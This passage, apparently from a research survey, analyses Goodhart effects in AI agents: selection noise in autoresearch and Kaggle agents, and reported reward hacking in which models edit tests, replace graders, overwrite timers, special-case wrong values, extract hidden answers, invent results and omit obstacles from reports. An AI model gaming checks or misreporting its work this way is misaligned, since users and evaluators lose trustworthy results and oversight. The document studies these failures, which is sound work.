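Results for six of the 13 models show how the rates varied. The hard versions of the tasks had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks.

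| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Exploit rate, standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Competence does not predict the exploit rate here. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of the tasks, but only o3 exploited the standard tasks. Thaman sorts the models by how far reinforcement learning dominated their training, and the exploit rates fit his sorting within each of the four companies. However, he could directly check the weights and training documents only for DeepSeek's pair of models.

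Exploit rates rose on the hard tasks for all 13 models, and Thaman concludes that shortcuts become attractive when honest work takes longer. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard tasks, compared with 12 on the standard ones. He says both versions offered the same opportunities to cheat, but this is doubtful because the hard tasks contained more decoys, which he lists elsewhere among the material an agent could exploit.

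Agents exploit tasks more often when they have more opportunity to do so. Removing stray files, protecting the scoring code and adding other safeguards cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no loss in tasks solved. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classed 57.1 per cent of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. A base rate therefore applies only to a particular model on a particular task, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling such rates into one figure.

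### Countdown-Code

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Countdown-Code*, where they trained the models themselves. The task is an arithmetic game in which the model must combine a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model gets one file with the problem and another with the code that checks the answer, and it can rewrite both. The proxy reward is whether the check passes. The true reward, which the training program never uses, is whether the answer solves the original problem. Because the researchers could compute both rewards, they could count hacks exactly.

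In the first experiment, eight openly available models went through a good deal of reinforcement learning with an exploitable grader. Only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the game.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. Following common practice, they kept every solution that passed the check. About 1.2 per cent of these, or roughly 190, were hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted, some when it could not find a correct answer. The fine-tuned models still hacked at a rate close to zero, but most began to exploit the check within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, ended up hacking 96.3 per cent of the time when it always gave its most probable output.

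Fine-tuning by itself could have caused the change, so Khalifa and colleagues ran a control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They removed the hacks from the fine-tuning examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78 per cent of the problems honestly, the best result of any condition they tried. Under the same optimization pressure, the model hacked almost all the time when a small share of the examples contained hacks. This is the clearest evidence that the starting distribution can matter as much as the pressure, although the control covered only one model.

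The share of hacks in the training data seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20 per cent after training on the full set, which contained about 190 hacks, but reached about 80 per cent after training on 2,000 examples, of which 100 (5 per cent) were hacks. Some models were less affected. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, hardly ever hacked, even after fine-tuning on the contaminated set.

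Fine-tuning may also influence which hack a model learns. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct overwrote the checking code, which was one of o4-mini's hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, left the checking code untouched and changed the target to a number it could reach. The two models also differ in size, so fine-tuning may not fully explain the difference.

These results come from models of at most about 8 billion parameters, in a small environment where each attempt is a single reply. To test whether the hacking carried over to other tasks, the researchers ran three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, with some tests visible and the rest hidden. Among the solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3 per cent before any of this training to 38 per cent after it. Unlike the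 hacks in the arithmetic game, most of the hacks on HumanEval copied answers from the visible tests into the code. These figures are less certain than those from the arithmetic game because another language model judged which solutions were hacks, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

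## Regressional Goodhart: keeping results that were partly luck

A coding agent can mislead its user without hacking anything. Suppose the developer's date library now passes every test and she wants it to run faster. She runs the agent a hundred times and keeps the version with the best time. Each timing also depends on what else the computer was doing, so part of that version's lead is probably luck.

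### How much of a winning score is luck

Write the proxy as M = G + Z, where G is a candidate's real value and Z is measurement noise that averages zero. If G and Z are independent and normally distributed, a candidate with score m has an expected real value of

E[G | M = m] = μ + k(m − μ), where k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z))

Here μ is the average over all candidates and Var is the variance. We choose k so that the remainder, G − kM, has zero covariance with M. The covariance of G with M is Var(G), because the noise Z is independent of G. The covariance of kM with M is k(Var(G) + Var(Z)). Setting the two equal gives the formula for k. For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so the score gives no information about the remainder. Each extra point of score therefore adds k points of expected real value.

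If the two variances are equal, k is one half, and a score 3 units above average predicts a real value 1.5 units above average. This also follows from symmetry, since G and Z enter the sum in the same way, so each accounts for half of the excess on average.

At the other extreme, all hundred versions of the library are equally fast, so Var(G) and k are both zero and the winner's whole lead is noise. The highest of a hundred normal draws averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the timings have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the developer can expect to record a false speed-up of about 5 per cent.

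Much weaker selection also produces the effect. The better of two equally good candidates scores 0.56 standard deviations above the mean on average, even though choosing between two applies at most 0.19 nats of pressure. Even the weakest agent will therefore show regressional Goodhart if it keeps the higher of two noisy scores, and so will a script that tries settings at random and does the same. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the term to language models.

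### Autoresearch and the random seed

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a loop in which a coding agent edits the training script of a small language model. After each edit the script trains the model for five minutes, and the agent keeps the edit if the model predicts validation text better than before. Garry's List reproduces a chart of one run, which had 83 experiments and 15 "kept improvements". Most of these adjust training settings, for example by using a smaller batch or a longer warm-up.

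In a Hacker News thread that simonpure started, a commenter pointed out that the last improvement on the chart was "random seed 42 -> 137". The seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as a network's initial weights. Nobody has a reason to expect 137 to be better than 42 in general. A comment on the project's GitHub page reportedly quotes Karpathy as finding in a later session that seed 137 did not help.

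adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that other gains also failed to replicate from one session to the next, and quotes Karpathy's remark that "these things are fragile". But at least some of the loop's gains were real, since the improvements adlrocha describes, applied together, cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

According to Fortune (2026), some critics said that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated tuning of machine-learning systems, which tends to rely on random variation or evolutionary search. When a commenter on Hacker News asked how the loop compared with tuning methods that use no language model, Karpathy replied that his agent can rewrite the code in any way and choose each experiment based on the last. Both kinds of system are subject to the regressional effect, since both keep whatever scores higher.

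The value of the seed change depends on the goal. The network trained with seed 137 may really predict new text slightly better, and someone who wants only that network can keep it. But the change is useless as advice on how to train the next one. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured a similar difference between a program and the idea behind it. They fixed written descriptions of ideas for 31 classification tasks, had agents write several independent programs for each description, and compared the selected program with fresh implementations of the same idea. The selected program did better by 0.38 accuracy-equivalent points in one setting and 0.45 in the other. An agent that attributes the selected program's score to the idea would overrate the idea by about that much. The estimate is shaky because it comes from a secondary analysis, and the differences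 fall to 0.20 and 0.14 without the most influential task.

### Validation and test scores in machine-learning agents

Machine-learning competitions allow a larger test, because every entry has two scores. The agent can compute a validation score from the data it was given, while the organisers compute a test score from data the agent never sees.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents on 22 Kaggle competitions. Each agent had 24 hours to draft, repair and improve a collection of programs, and then submitted the one with the highest validation score. The researchers counted how often the submission would have won a medal. They also tracked one agent's results hour by hour. Its validation results kept improving, but its test results levelled off and then fell slightly.

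When the agents still searched by validation score but the researchers picked the final program by test score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. When test scores guided the search as well, the total gain was between 9.4 and 16.6 points. Picking the final program by test score accounted for all of this gain for two of the agents, and for more than 60 per cent of it for the two that always refined their current best program. Much of the loss therefore came at the last step, when an agent had already written a better program but submitted another.

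These figures overstate the loss, however, because finite test sets also give noisy scores. Among a hundred equally good programs, the one with the best test score would still score about 2.5 standard deviations of test noise above the average. Selection by validation score would then appear to have missed a better program when there was none.

The slight decline in test results affects which label fits, because an extremal effect would make the goal fall as selection gets harder. Toledo and colleagues suggested that overfitting (tuning to quirks of the validation data) might be a fundamental limit on such agents. In *AIRA2*, an overlapping team, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), suspected the scoring procedure instead. In the earlier design, the agents divided the data themselves and reported their own scores. A program could score highest because of an easy split or a bug, and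 the agent would then build on it.

The new system divided the data once, before the search began. It reserved one tenth to guide the search and another tenth to choose the final program, hid the answers for both, and computed every score outside the agent's workspace. On 30 competitions, the submitted programs ranked on average at the 71.8th percentile of human entries after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours. Without the new procedure, the figures were 56.8 and 56.3. The differences are 15.0 and 19.7 points, though the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. Choosing the final programs by their test scores would still have raised the average by about four points.

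Choosing the final program by the tenth of the data that guided the search and choosing it by the untouched tenth worked almost equally well, and test results kept rising under both. If the agents had overfitted the tenth that guided them, choosing by it should have worked clearly worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise caused the earlier decline, though they expect that real overfitting could still appear with more computing power. Their procedure changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the decline came from lucky splits, bugs, or agents that inflated their own scores. The decline is still poor evidence for extremal Goodhart, because once the scores were consistent, the search ran for three days without a decline.

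The size of the gap also depends on how an agent uses its time. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared five methods on 29 Kaggle competitions, using the same model and 24 hours for each.

| Method | Percentile when the validation score picks | Percentile when the test score picks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
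| Each attempt refines the latest | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Each attempt refines the best so far | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Attempts balance high scores against less-tried programs | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Independent attempts (best-of-n) | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

Best-of-n and the continuous session produced about equally good programs, but best-of-n lost five more percentile points when choosing among them. Running three sessions in parallel had a similar drawback on a harder set of 14 tasks. It improved the best available program by 2.5 points but the submitted one by only 1.3, and the 1.3-point gain is well within the error bars.

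Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found this to be much less of a problem. They gave research agents eight tasks, and their software computed every score on a fixed validation set that the agents could not open. A second agent then received the training data and a summary of the first agent's method, at most 32 or 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The second agent largely matched the first agent's results without any access to the validation set. Such a short summary can carry little information about the quirks of that set, so the match suggests that most of the gains were real.

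To check that their method could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on untouched data. This advantage disappeared when a second agent worked from a summary.

Like the *AIRA2* procedure, their default setup doesn't let an agent design its own measurement. The validation sets were also large, with at least 5,000 examples for most tasks. If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, its measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points on 5,000 examples and 2.1 points on 200. The agents that lost most to selection chose by scores on splits they had made themselves.

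### When the highest score is the best bet

If every candidate's score is equally noisy, k is the same positive number for all of them, so ranking them by score also ranks them by expected real value. The top scorer is therefore still the best choice, which is why Garrabrant considered the variant benign. Selecting from more candidates also raises the top scorer's expected real value. With both variances equal to 1, that value is 1.1 units above average when there are 10 candidates, 1.8 when there are 100 and 2.3 when there are 1,000.

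The highest score can be the wrong choice if some scores are noisier than others. For example, two programs might come from a population whose real values have a variance of 1. The first scores 3 units above average on a small validation set with a noise variance of 1, so its k is 0.5 and its expected real value is 1.5 above average. The second scores 2.5 above average on a larger set with a noise variance of 0.25, so its k is 0.8 and its expected real value is 2 above average. The second program is the better choice despite its lower score.

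Something similar may explain why best-of-n chose so badly. Brilliantov and colleagues point out that each independent attempt designed its own validation split, so the harness ranked scores that were not on a common scale. A continuous session can use one split throughout. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test its main prediction, that the gap grows with the number of different validation methods rather than the number of submissions.

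Announcing a lucky winning score as a discovery does more harm than losing a few places in a competition. If a research agent tests a hundred worthless changes and reports the best result, that result will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A single worthless change would do that well only 0.6 per cent of the time, so a reader who hears only about the winner will take it for strong evidence. This can happen even if the agent fabricates nothing, special-cases no tests and reports every number accurately.

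Selection noise can also mislead researchers who compare two methods. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) searched for reward functions with an evolutionary algorithm and with random search. During the search, which scored each candidate on three random seeds per task, the evolutionary algorithm's best candidate beat random search's best by 0.707 to 0.610. On ten fresh seeds per task, the best random-search finalist led by 0.632 to 0.596. The scores of all three evolutionary finalists fell, as the winner's curse predicts, but those of all three random-search finalists rose, which selection noise cannot explain. The paper presents the winner's curse as an after-the-fact interpretation and notes that the two sets of seeds may have differed in difficulty.

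### Checking a winner

The most direct remedy is to run each candidate again with new seeds. Averaging four runs divides the noise variance by four, which raises k from 0.5 to 0.8 if the two variances started out equal. Comparisons between agents also need repeated runs, and the instructions for *MLE-bench*, the source of the Kaggle tasks above, recommend at least three seeds for each evaluation. Repeats are needed even when the seed is fixed. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) states that two runs of one agent with identical seeds and hardware can end with meaningfully different scores, because the agent makes different edits in each run.

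Repeating every run takes a lot of compute, so some research loops repeat only the doubtful cases. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first measures how much the score varies between seeds, and later reruns its best result on new seeds before crediting the gain. *AutoScientists* (2026) accepts a new program immediately if it beats the current champion by more than twice the standard deviation of the noise. If the lead is smaller, it runs the program again and accepts it only if it beats the champion a second time.

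Such a rule works poorly if the champion's own score was lucky, so rerunning the champion matters as much as rerunning the challenger. Suppose the champion's stored score is 1.5 standard deviations too high, and a new program is really better than the champion by one standard deviation. If the noise is normally distributed, the new program passes the *AutoScientists* rule only about 10 per cent of the time. Rerunning the champion often enough to establish its true level would raise that to about 73 per cent.

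Testing an idea with a new implementation can be more useful than rerunning an existing one with a new seed. Ning and colleagues estimated that, on a fixed budget, running each implementation on one seed gives the most precise result. Two seeds are better only when writing an implementation uses roughly 10 to 13 times as much of the budget as running it on another seed.

A second measure removes the bias in the reported score if it was not used in the selection and its errors are independent of the first measure's. In the equal-variance example, a winner that scored 3 units above average is expected to score 1.5 units above average on the second measure, which equals its expected real value. If the scoring code is wrong, rerunning it with new seeds does not make the errors independent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw a bug that produced perfect validation scores however the data were split,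 so rerunning the program would have repeated the false result.

Fresh test data serve the same purpose until someone uses them to select. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* chose its final reward functions by their scores on the ten fresh seeds, so it calls those scores selection scores too. If three finalists are equally good, the best fresh score is still 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. If the user can try several candidates on the real task, the final choice can wait for those results. Toledo and colleagues found that taking the three programs with the highest validation scores, and counting whichever did best on the test, recovered about 10 points of medal rate.

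Shrinking the gap between validation and test scores does not always improve results. Brilliantov and colleagues tried three ways to shrink it for best-of-n with a 12-hour budget. Starting every attempt from a shared baseline with a common validation method cut the gap from 5.4 percentile points to 2.0, but the submitted programs did slightly worse because the best available program scored almost five points lower. A hidden validation set reduced the gap to 4.5 points but did not improve the submitted programs. Stricter instructions on validation reduced it to 3.8 points and improved the submitted programs by about one point. The experiment was too small to rank the three methods confidently.

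Bertran and colleagues instead told their agent only whether each submission had beaten the previous best, and it did as well as or better than agents that saw the full score. This restriction also makes it possible to bound the gap between the measured and true error rates. With at most 50 submissions, the first of which always counts as an improvement, there are only N = C(49, j − 1) possible histories that end in the j-th improvement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate measured on n validation examples is then within √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)) of the true one. For 5,000 examples, this comes to 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

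For a given trained model, the bound covers the luck of which validation examples were used, but not the luck of training. An agent under this regime could still change the random seed from 42 to 137, be told that the result had improved, and keep the change.

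## Causal Goodhart: padding metrics and editing tests

A result that won by luck usually scores lower when measured again. Remeasuring does not reveal when an agent has raised its score without doing the work, for example by editing a test, because the edited test passes every time it runs.

### A second route to the score

Normally the goal causes the proxy: when the developer's library reads more dates correctly, more of her tests pass. The score is M = G + T, where G is the number of her fifty original tests that the library really passes, and T is the number of extra passes from anything else, such as an edited expected date. Honest repairs have T = 0, so if all the observed repairs are honest, M always equals G in the data, and E[G | M = 50] = 50.

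Statisticians write do(M = 50) for setting M to 50 directly, regardless of what would normally determine it. If the agent does this while the library is unrepaired, E[G | do(M = 50)] = 42. The past agreement between M and G can't be used to predict this value, because it comes from cases where nobody set M directly.

This takes very little search, because a single edit to the test file is enough. But the agent needs a way to affect the score through its actions, and enough competence to find and use it.

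In 2017, Garrabrant had no good AI example of the causal variant, and he wrote in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that AI systems could easily avoid such errors in the environments where they might arise. Coding agents with access to their own tests and scoring scripts have since produced many examples. He may still have been right that AI systems can avoid causal errors, since many agents that edit their tests show signs of knowing that this bypasses the work.

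### Padding a score

Test suites are a poor guide to the quality of a web page, so companies also use AI judges. *The Verification Horizon* describes one that scores a page's screenshots and source code against a checklist of about 26 items. The judge ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.905, but it agreed with people on only 34 to 41 per cent of individual comparisons.

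Static judges of this kind worked badly as a training reward. The models learned to write ever longer code for the pages' appearance and behaviour, which inflated their scores. The Qwen Team then built a judge that also uses the page. A planning model lists clicks, scrolls and form entries, a program carries them out in a browser, and the judge scores the recording and the code together. With this judge as the reward, code length stayed stable and the models scored higher on test tasks.

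Random errors by the static judges can't explain the growth in length. They would sometimes favour long pages and sometimes short ones, so training wouldn't steadily increase length. The growth suggests that length raises the score even when it doesn't improve the page.

An agent can also pad code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. If the developer asks for higher coverage, the agent can write a single test that calls every function in the library and checks none of the results. Coverage jumps, but the new test catches only outright crashes. The main studies of test gaming don't report a separate rate for this trick.

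If the developer reads only the agent's final report, the report becomes the proxy, and the agent can pad that too. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models small programming tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. The agents cheated in 467 of 840 episodes. According to two AI judges, the agent's report clearly explained the contradiction in only 30 per cent of those episodes. In 22 per cent, the agent reported or implied that the code followed the specification.

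OpenAI has noticed the problem in its own models. In the system card describing its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, it found them "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-Zero went further and invented an experimental result, reporting accuracy figures for a model it had never trained. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model fabricated input data and cited sources it had not consulted.

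*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a less obvious case. The numbers that Claude Fable 5.2 said its solutions used differed slightly from the ones in its code, and the difference materially changed what the solutions did. At first peralice took the grader's warnings for false alarms because the model's account sounded honest. peralice describes the findings as very tentative. All of these are single cases, so they do not show how often research agents invent results.

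An exaggerated result can come from selected noise rather than causal Goodhart, as when an agent reports the best of a hundred random seeds. Repeated runs would reveal this. An agent that makes up an accuracy figure has set the proxy directly, which is causal Goodhart. Averaging four of its reports would not help, because the same agent writes all four, so someone has to recompute the figure from the code.

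A bug that produces a perfect score by accident is harder to classify. The agent did not try to game the score, but a search loop that keeps the highest-scoring solution will preserve the bug.

### Timers, scorers and stored answers

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, describes how several models tampered with its tasks. Most examples come from OpenAI's o3. In one run, o3 replaced the program that judged its answers with one that always reported success. In another, it made every comparison with the correct answer come out as equal. On a task that rewarded speed, it found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already computed, and disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so its program appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

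METR counted 39 hacks in 128 runs, or 30 per cent, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On HCAST, a broader set of software tasks, it counted 8 in 1,087, or 0.7 per cent. The hacks on RE-Bench all came from three tasks:

- In a task to speed up a training script, o3 computed the answer in advance and stored it in all 21 runs.
- In a task about solving programming contests, it hacked 12 of 28 runs, by replacing the evaluator or looking for leaked solutions.
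- In a task to speed up a program for graphics processors, it hacked 6 of 24 runs, by overwriting the timer or copying the grader's answer.

METR's first explanation for the difference between the two task sets is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may also have suggested the idea. That fits the view that causal Goodhart depends on which ways of changing the score are available to the agent. But the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, and METR ran them with different scaffolding, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

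The counts could be too high or too low. METR found hacks on RE-Bench by looking for suspiciously high scores and then reading every run of the three affected tasks. On HCAST, where scores cannot exceed 1, another model flagged suspect runs for people to review. When METR tried both methods on runs by an older model, both found the same two hacks, the monitoring model found two more, and the check for high scores found one more. METR therefore warns that it may have missed many others.

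On the other hand, the counts include attempts that failed. In many runs of the contest task, o3 wrongly assumed that the answers were available and wrote code to read them. METR counted these runs as reward hacking, but the code couldn't have raised the score, so they show an attempt at causal Goodhart without the effect.

### How often agents edit tests

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues gave three commercial agents ten minutes for each of 154 hard contest problems. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex wrote test answers into its code, or read them from the test file, 0.7 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Code did so 2.1 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini CLI never did. Only Gemini CLI changed the test files before its program had passed, on one problem. On five others it deleted the test file after passing, probably out of a trained habit of tidying up.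 These deletions did not raise its score, and the researchers did not count them as reward hacking.

The other nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex used the stored answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but all three clearly hacked more often when the tests were faulty.

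Hacking also takes some skill. Two of Claude Code's three hacks on the sound problems failed even the visible tests.

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues altered the tests for tasks from two standard coding benchmarks so that no program could follow the specification and pass every test. They either changed one expected value or added a test that contradicted an existing one. They then checked that the original programmers' fixes failed the altered SWE-bench tests. The pass rate therefore measures cheating without a judge.

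GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, which involve repairs to real software projects, when the tests contained one wrong value, and on 54 per cent when the tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the single-function problems from LiveCodeBench when the tests contained one wrong value. The agents had tools for reading and changing files on SWE-bench but no tools on LiveCodeBench, which may explain part of the difference.

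When the SWE-bench tests contradicted each other, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79 per cent of their cheating by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 spread theirs across four methods, each accounting for more than 14 per cent: editing tests, special-casing, changing how the program compares values, and recording earlier calls so that the same input could produce two different outputs.

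Test editing was much rarer in the experiment Ozer and Nti ran in September and October 2026. They wrote 20 small tasks and told each agent to follow the specification and not to modify the test file. They also told it that they would accept the work when all tests passed. Each model worked through 120 episodes.

| Model | Episodes with cheating | Edited the test file | Changed the solution to fit the wrong test | Clearly explained the conflict |
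|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 103 | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 65 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 69 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 83 | 70 |

The last column counts only episodes with cheating. Ozer and Nti added the final two models after the preregistered part of the study, so those results are exploratory.

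The agent edited a test file in only 27 of the 467 episodes with cheating, about 6 per cent. In the rest, it left the tests alone and wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass them. We can't infer a trend from the contrast with *ImpossibleBench*, because the tasks and most of the models differed. An agent can special-case one wrong value in a ten-line function far more easily than a contradiction in a large project.

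Failure appears to increase cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate on contradictory tests from 33 to 38 per cent. In an exploratory analysis of the three models that cheated in their registered study, Ozer and Nti found that cheating rose from 68 to 86 per cent when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism. A threat to shut the model down had no such effect. In their planned analysis, which combined the two kinds of pressure, the effect did not survive correction for multiple comparisons.

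### Suspect behaviour during training

*The Verification Horizon* reports rates of suspect behaviour during training, where the optimization pressure is stronger. An automated reviewer read a Qwen-Turbo model's runs on software repair tasks and sorted the suspect behaviour into seven kinds. The model passed 60.0 per cent of the tasks overall.

| Behaviour | Share of runs (%) | Pass rate in those runs (%) |
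|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1 | 56.6 |
| Writing a repair with the evaluator in mind | 8.8 | 56.4 |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Looking up a repair elsewhere | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Retrieving material that contains the solution | 4.3 | 72.3 |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7 | 47.3 |

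Runs with tampering passed less often than average. The Qwen Team suggests that its earlier precautions had reduced the reward for known tricks. For example, it had removed later changes from project histories and switched off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

Another possible reason is that agents tamper mostly on tasks they can't solve. If their chance of passing those tasks without tampering was 20 per cent, a pass rate of 47 per cent would mean that tampering had more than doubled it. A fair estimate of the benefit would compare runs on the same task with and without tampering.

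The team then added a monitor that penalised suspicious ways of getting information, such as searching for the original fix. On three versions of SWE-bench, the average share of runs that passed without triggering the monitor rose from 40.2 to 60.5 per cent, while the share that passed but triggered it fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent. The total pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from 68.8 to 61.1 per cent, so a company that looked only at the total would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

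The improvement in clean passes may be partly circular, because the team used the monitor both to train the model and to decide which passes were clean. A model that had learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed would also score well. The team tries to limit this problem by looking for new tricks during training and adding them to the monitor's list.

### Rates for newer models

According to the notes on Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, or 20.0 per cent when the prompt warned against hacking. The older Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0 per cent without the warning and 37.5 per cent with it. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the same kind of warning cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0 to 31.6 per cent.

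The security company Gray Swan later tested reward hacking in 25 scenarios. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that models from those two companies took the first seven places.

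These rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Ozer and Nti's 120 episodes and hacked at a rate of 4.1 per cent in Gray Swan's test, but it cheated about 30 per cent of the time on a benchmark peralice is helping to develop. Fable 5.2 matched Opus 5.5's rate in Gray Swan's test but cheated about a third as often on the other benchmark.

A low rate may also mean that a model has learned to recognise tests or has given up only the most obvious tricks. On a task to speed up a program, Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of its work outside the part the grader measured. It also tuned its program to the examples in the evaluation. peralice estimates that the model exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, even though it takes planted shortcuts much less often.

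### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

Cheating can make a measurement almost useless even when people detect it. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This horizon is the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had evaluated with its standard harness. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

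| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving it out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 80 per cent if it counts as success. Leaving out the six cheating attempts gives 50 per cent, but from only four attempts. When METR left out cheating attempts, it had no usable data for several of its most informative long tasks.

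None of the three methods recovers the model's ability without cheating. The 11.3-hour estimate counts cheating attempts as failures, so it may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Any cheating that METR missed would have pushed the estimate up. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's.

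METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. Some of the benchmark results came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Which hacks are causal

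Edited tests, replaced timers and invented accuracy figures fit the causal label well. The first two no longer raise the score if the developer scores the agent's code with the original tests, timer and scoring program, as in the causal test described earlier. An invented accuracy figure no longer raises it if she computes the accuracy herself.

A program that special-cases one test input will still pass when the developer runs it against her untouched test file. Likewise, a judge that rewards length will favour a padded web page even if the page comes from a random sample and nobody trained the model to write at length.

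One can still call both causal, because the agent, or the company that trained it, raised the score in a way that bypasses the goal. But protecting the test file stops only test editing. Almost all the cheating that Ozer and Nti observed was special-casing, so this protection would have prevented little of it.

### Confusion or optimization

The high rates in *ImpossibleBench* and in Ozer and Nti's experiment come from tasks that no agent could complete honestly. Perhaps the agents were confused by contradictory instructions and were not trying to raise a score.

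In 97 per cent of the episodes in which Ozer and Nti found cheating, two AI judges agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict between test and specification in its reasoning. In 34 per cent, the agent described its own approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. These figures may be too low for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, because the judges saw only summaries of their reasoning.

The agents that edited tests had been instructed not to. All four prompts that Zhong and colleagues compared on their LiveCodeBench tasks included an instruction in capital letters not to modify the tests, and their main experiments also prohibited it. Some agents may have seen the edit as a helpful correction. In Ozer and Nti's study, Qwen3.7-Plus described one such edit as a bug fix, and DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that the ban might be meant only for normal cases.

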